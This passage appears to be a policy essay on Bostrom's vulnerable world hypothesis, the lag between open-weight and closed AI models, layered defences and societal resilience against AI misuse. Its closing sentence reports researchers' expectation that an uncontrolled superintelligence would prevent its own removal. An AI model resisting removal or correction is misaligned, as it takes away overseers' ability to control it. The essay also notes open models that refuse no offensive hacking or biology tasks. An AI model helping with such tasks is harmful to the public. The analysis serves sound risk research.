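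One answer is to build the system in advance but leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom thinks it would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He concedes that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which anyone who takes power could use. To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information they need. He adds that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a rushed and worse version later.

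False accusations are a serious problem because the people the police are looking for are so rare. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,000 of them in a world of eight billion. A test that identified 99% of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else would flag about 800,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 100 would be dangerous. Bostrom expects that the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed, though hardly anyone would support it before then.

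Other critics doubt that the world is heading towards such a technology. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), replying to an early version of the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that progress is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is also hard to test, because however many inventions turn out to be harmless, the next one could be the black ball. People who disagree about the odds will also disagree about how much liberty to give up.

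Even someone who accepts the hypothesis has a reason to doubt the remedy. The officers in the Panopticon would review almost nothing but false alarms, and radiologists and baggage screeners in that position miss a large share of what they are looking for. A system on standby would be worse, because its staff would have handled no real cases. Bostrom worries mainly that the wrong people could use such a system effectively, but after thirty years without a real case it might work badly no matter who ran it.

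### How open-weight models change the number of people to watch

While only closed models can help with a dangerous project, the people who need watching are the customers of a few companies, and each company can see what its customers ask. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, everyone who can run it needs watching. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models had passed a billion downloads from one site by March 2026, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*.

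Far fewer than a billion people can run the best open models, though. One person or program can download a model many times, and the largest models need expensive hardware. According to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the suggested setup for the Kimi K3 model uses 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top one on the index Mozilla used. Someone without a data centre can still rent the hardware, but the supplier then has a chance to check who they are. As small models improve, fewer people will need to rent, so these checks will cover fewer people.

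Open models follow closed ones quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of the best open models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached them. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Companies may have had private models with those scores earlier, so the full gap could be longer.

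The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry compared models for the research group Epoch AI and found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A few months earlier, the British government's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again.

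These gaps limit what rules on closed models can prevent. Suppose a new closed model could help people do serious harm and its developer blocks all such use, but an open model with no safeguards reaches the same ability three months later. If people attempt the misuse at a steady rate and switch to the open model as soon as they can, the developer's safeguards prevent 2.5% of the misuse over ten years (three months out of 120). With a gap of six and a half months, they prevent about 5%.

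The real share is probably higher, because some people would misuse a chatbot on impulse but never set up their own model. But a determined group planning an attack would wait.

### What a few months could be used for

The delay is worth much more if somebody uses it to build a defence. The table assumes that work on the defence starts as soon as the closed model has the dangerous ability, and that nobody can misuse the ability until an open model has it too.

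| Time needed to build the defence | Months exposed with a 3-month gap | Months exposed with a 6.5-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 3 | 0 |
| 1 year | 9 | 5.5 |
| 5 years | 57 | 53.5 |

Software is the best case, because engineers can often fix a flaw within weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 13 large American firms early access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a study that compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws. The gain was about 40% when compared with 26 large firms from outside China, which are a fairer comparison. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, and the study counted flaws disclosed rather than fixed.

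The same article reports that some restricted models are only slightly more capable than open ones. In simulated company networks, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of its objectives, while an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek met 73% at a fraction of the price. The gap was larger in the harder of two scenarios, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

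Finding flaws faster helps only if the fixes reach users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open model could exploit flaws after developers had fixed them but before users received the updates. Some of the time should therefore go into delivering updates faster. There may also be too few people to respond to attacks. So many critical flaws became public in October 2026 that some called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that responders were strained, though he takes this as a sign that the system is working.

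Defences against a pandemic take longer. Bostrom's list includes monitoring for outbreaks, expanding public health services and improving air filtration. A country can't refit the ventilation in its schools and offices in three months, or even a year. The last row of the table is therefore the realistic one for biology, and a delay of a few months at the end makes little difference unless the work began years earlier.

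### Several barriers instead of one

A regime designed for imperfect compliance puts several barriers between a violation and the harm, and prepares to limit the damage if they all fail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) explains where the barriers could go by dividing the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects.

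Most AI safety rules act on the first two steps, by limiting which capabilities exist or who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to get harder as falling costs let more people train models. *Societal adaptation* covers the last three steps, and takes existing capabilities and who has them as given.

Suppose a terrorist group wants to use AI to attack a city's power grid. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through agreements to prosecute such attacks across borders. *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for example by using AI to find and repair weaknesses first. *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, for example by having backup generators in hospitals and rehearsing how to restart the grid.

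If three independent barriers each stop 90% of the attempts that reach them, the share that gets through all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. A single barrier would have to be 99.9% effective to do as well. This is why layers are attractive to anyone who doubts that inspectors can be near-perfect.

The calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose instead that some attempts defeat all three at once because the barriers share a weakness. In every row of the table below, each barrier still stops 90% of attempts when tested alone.

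| Attempts that exploit a shared weakness | Attempts that get through all three |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If the barriers share a weakness that affects one attempt in 20, fifty times as many attempts get through as the simple calculation predicts. In the last row, three barriers stop no more attempts than one would. A government that tested each barrier separately would get the same results in all four rows, so it also has to run seeded tests through the whole path.

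Open-weight models show how separate safeguards can share a weakness. Someone who runs an open model at home may face none of the developer's refusals, monitoring or account suspensions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it.

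Adding a fourth barrier of the same kind would barely help. If 5% of attempts avoid everything the developer does, about 5% still get through. A barrier that works differently, such as screening DNA orders, would cut that to 0.5% if it stopped 90% of those attempts. Attackers can also choose their route, so once a weakness becomes known, a larger share of attempts will exploit it, and a barrier that used to stop 90% of attempts may stop far fewer.

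Even layered defenses will probably fail at least once if there are enough attempts, and a single failure could be catastrophic. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. So what happens after a success matters as much as how rare successes are.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) centre their approach on this kind of preparation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to improve quickly and capable models to stay widely available, so they want a broad set of defences in addition to making the models themselves safe. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying new risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether they worked.

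Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. This makes some dangers less worrying, but it is a problem for a strategy based on resilience. A hospital needs approval, money and training before it can replace an insecure computer system, while a criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out. Bernardi and colleagues similarly point out that society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood.

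### Would the defences survive quiet years?

Preparation can lose support for the same reasons that enforcement does. American voters rewarded presidents for disaster relief, but there was no detectable reward for preparedness. Malaria programmes often lost their funding after they worked. After ten years without a pandemic, a stockpile of protective masks looks as wasteful as an idle inspector.

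When all the layers weaken together, the share of attempts that get through also rises much faster than it does at any single layer. Suppose a country faces ten serious attempts a year, and three independent layers each stop 90% of the attempts that reach them. It can expect one successful attempt a century. If budget cuts reduce each layer to 70%, 2.7% of attempts get through, and the country can expect a successful one about every four years. Since the same legislature often pays for all the layers, they may well weaken together.

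Layers should hold up better than a single barrier in one respect, because near misses keep people alert. An inspectorate that is the only barrier learns of its failures from the damage they cause. With three barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, and ten attempts a year, about one attempt a year gets past the first barrier, and the second usually stops it. The people who run the first barrier then learn of a failure that hurt nobody, provided the people who run the second tell them.

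Some defences are useful even if no one ever misuses AI. Better ventilation reduces ordinary flu, outbreak monitoring finds natural diseases, and software companies have to fix flaws no matter who finds them. A vaccine stockpile against one engineered virus has no everyday use, so its budget would be much easier to cut.

### Which misuse could a society tolerate?

Even Bostrom accepts a few violations in some cases. In his example of a much worse version of global warming, dangerous emissions take time to accumulate, so governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few escaping.

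| Kind of misuse | What could limit the damage | Is tolerance plausible? |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and phishing | Staff training, warnings and limits on who can see sensitive data | Yes, since each act does limited harm |
| Election manipulation | Labels on genuine media, investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote | Usually, if someone detects it in time |
| Attacks on software and infrastructure | Faster repairs, backups and rehearsed recovery | For most attacks, but critics disagree about the worst |
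| Engineered pandemics | Early detection, clean air, vaccines | Only if the outbreak can be contained |

In cybersecurity, governments seem to have accepted that they cannot keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it. In June 2026, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that it is no longer possible to restrict AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users, so organisations have to prepare. Attacks on software happen every day, which gives defenders constant practice and makes their budgets easy to justify.

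Not everyone thinks preparation is enough. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* answers a critic who points to hacking and biological weapons and expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many other fields. He concludes that governments should take "extraordinary" steps, including restricting what companies can release. The essay argues for resilience instead, though it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly new dangers will appear. If they appear one at a time, a society can learn from the first small disasters, but if several appear within months, it may still be repairing its software when the next one arrives.

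The case against tolerating some misuse is strongest for pandemics. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five moderately skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. Faster detection and cleaner air might limit a less contagious pathogen to a local outbreak, which a society could survive and then strengthen its defences. The same measures might save many lives against the pathogen Bostrom describes without preventing a catastrophe, and nobody knows in advance which kind an attacker would make.

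Researchers disagree about whether there would be any remedy for harm from superintelligence. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important positions, much as antitrust agencies overrule companies. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, expect that an uncontrolled superintelligence would prevent its own removal.
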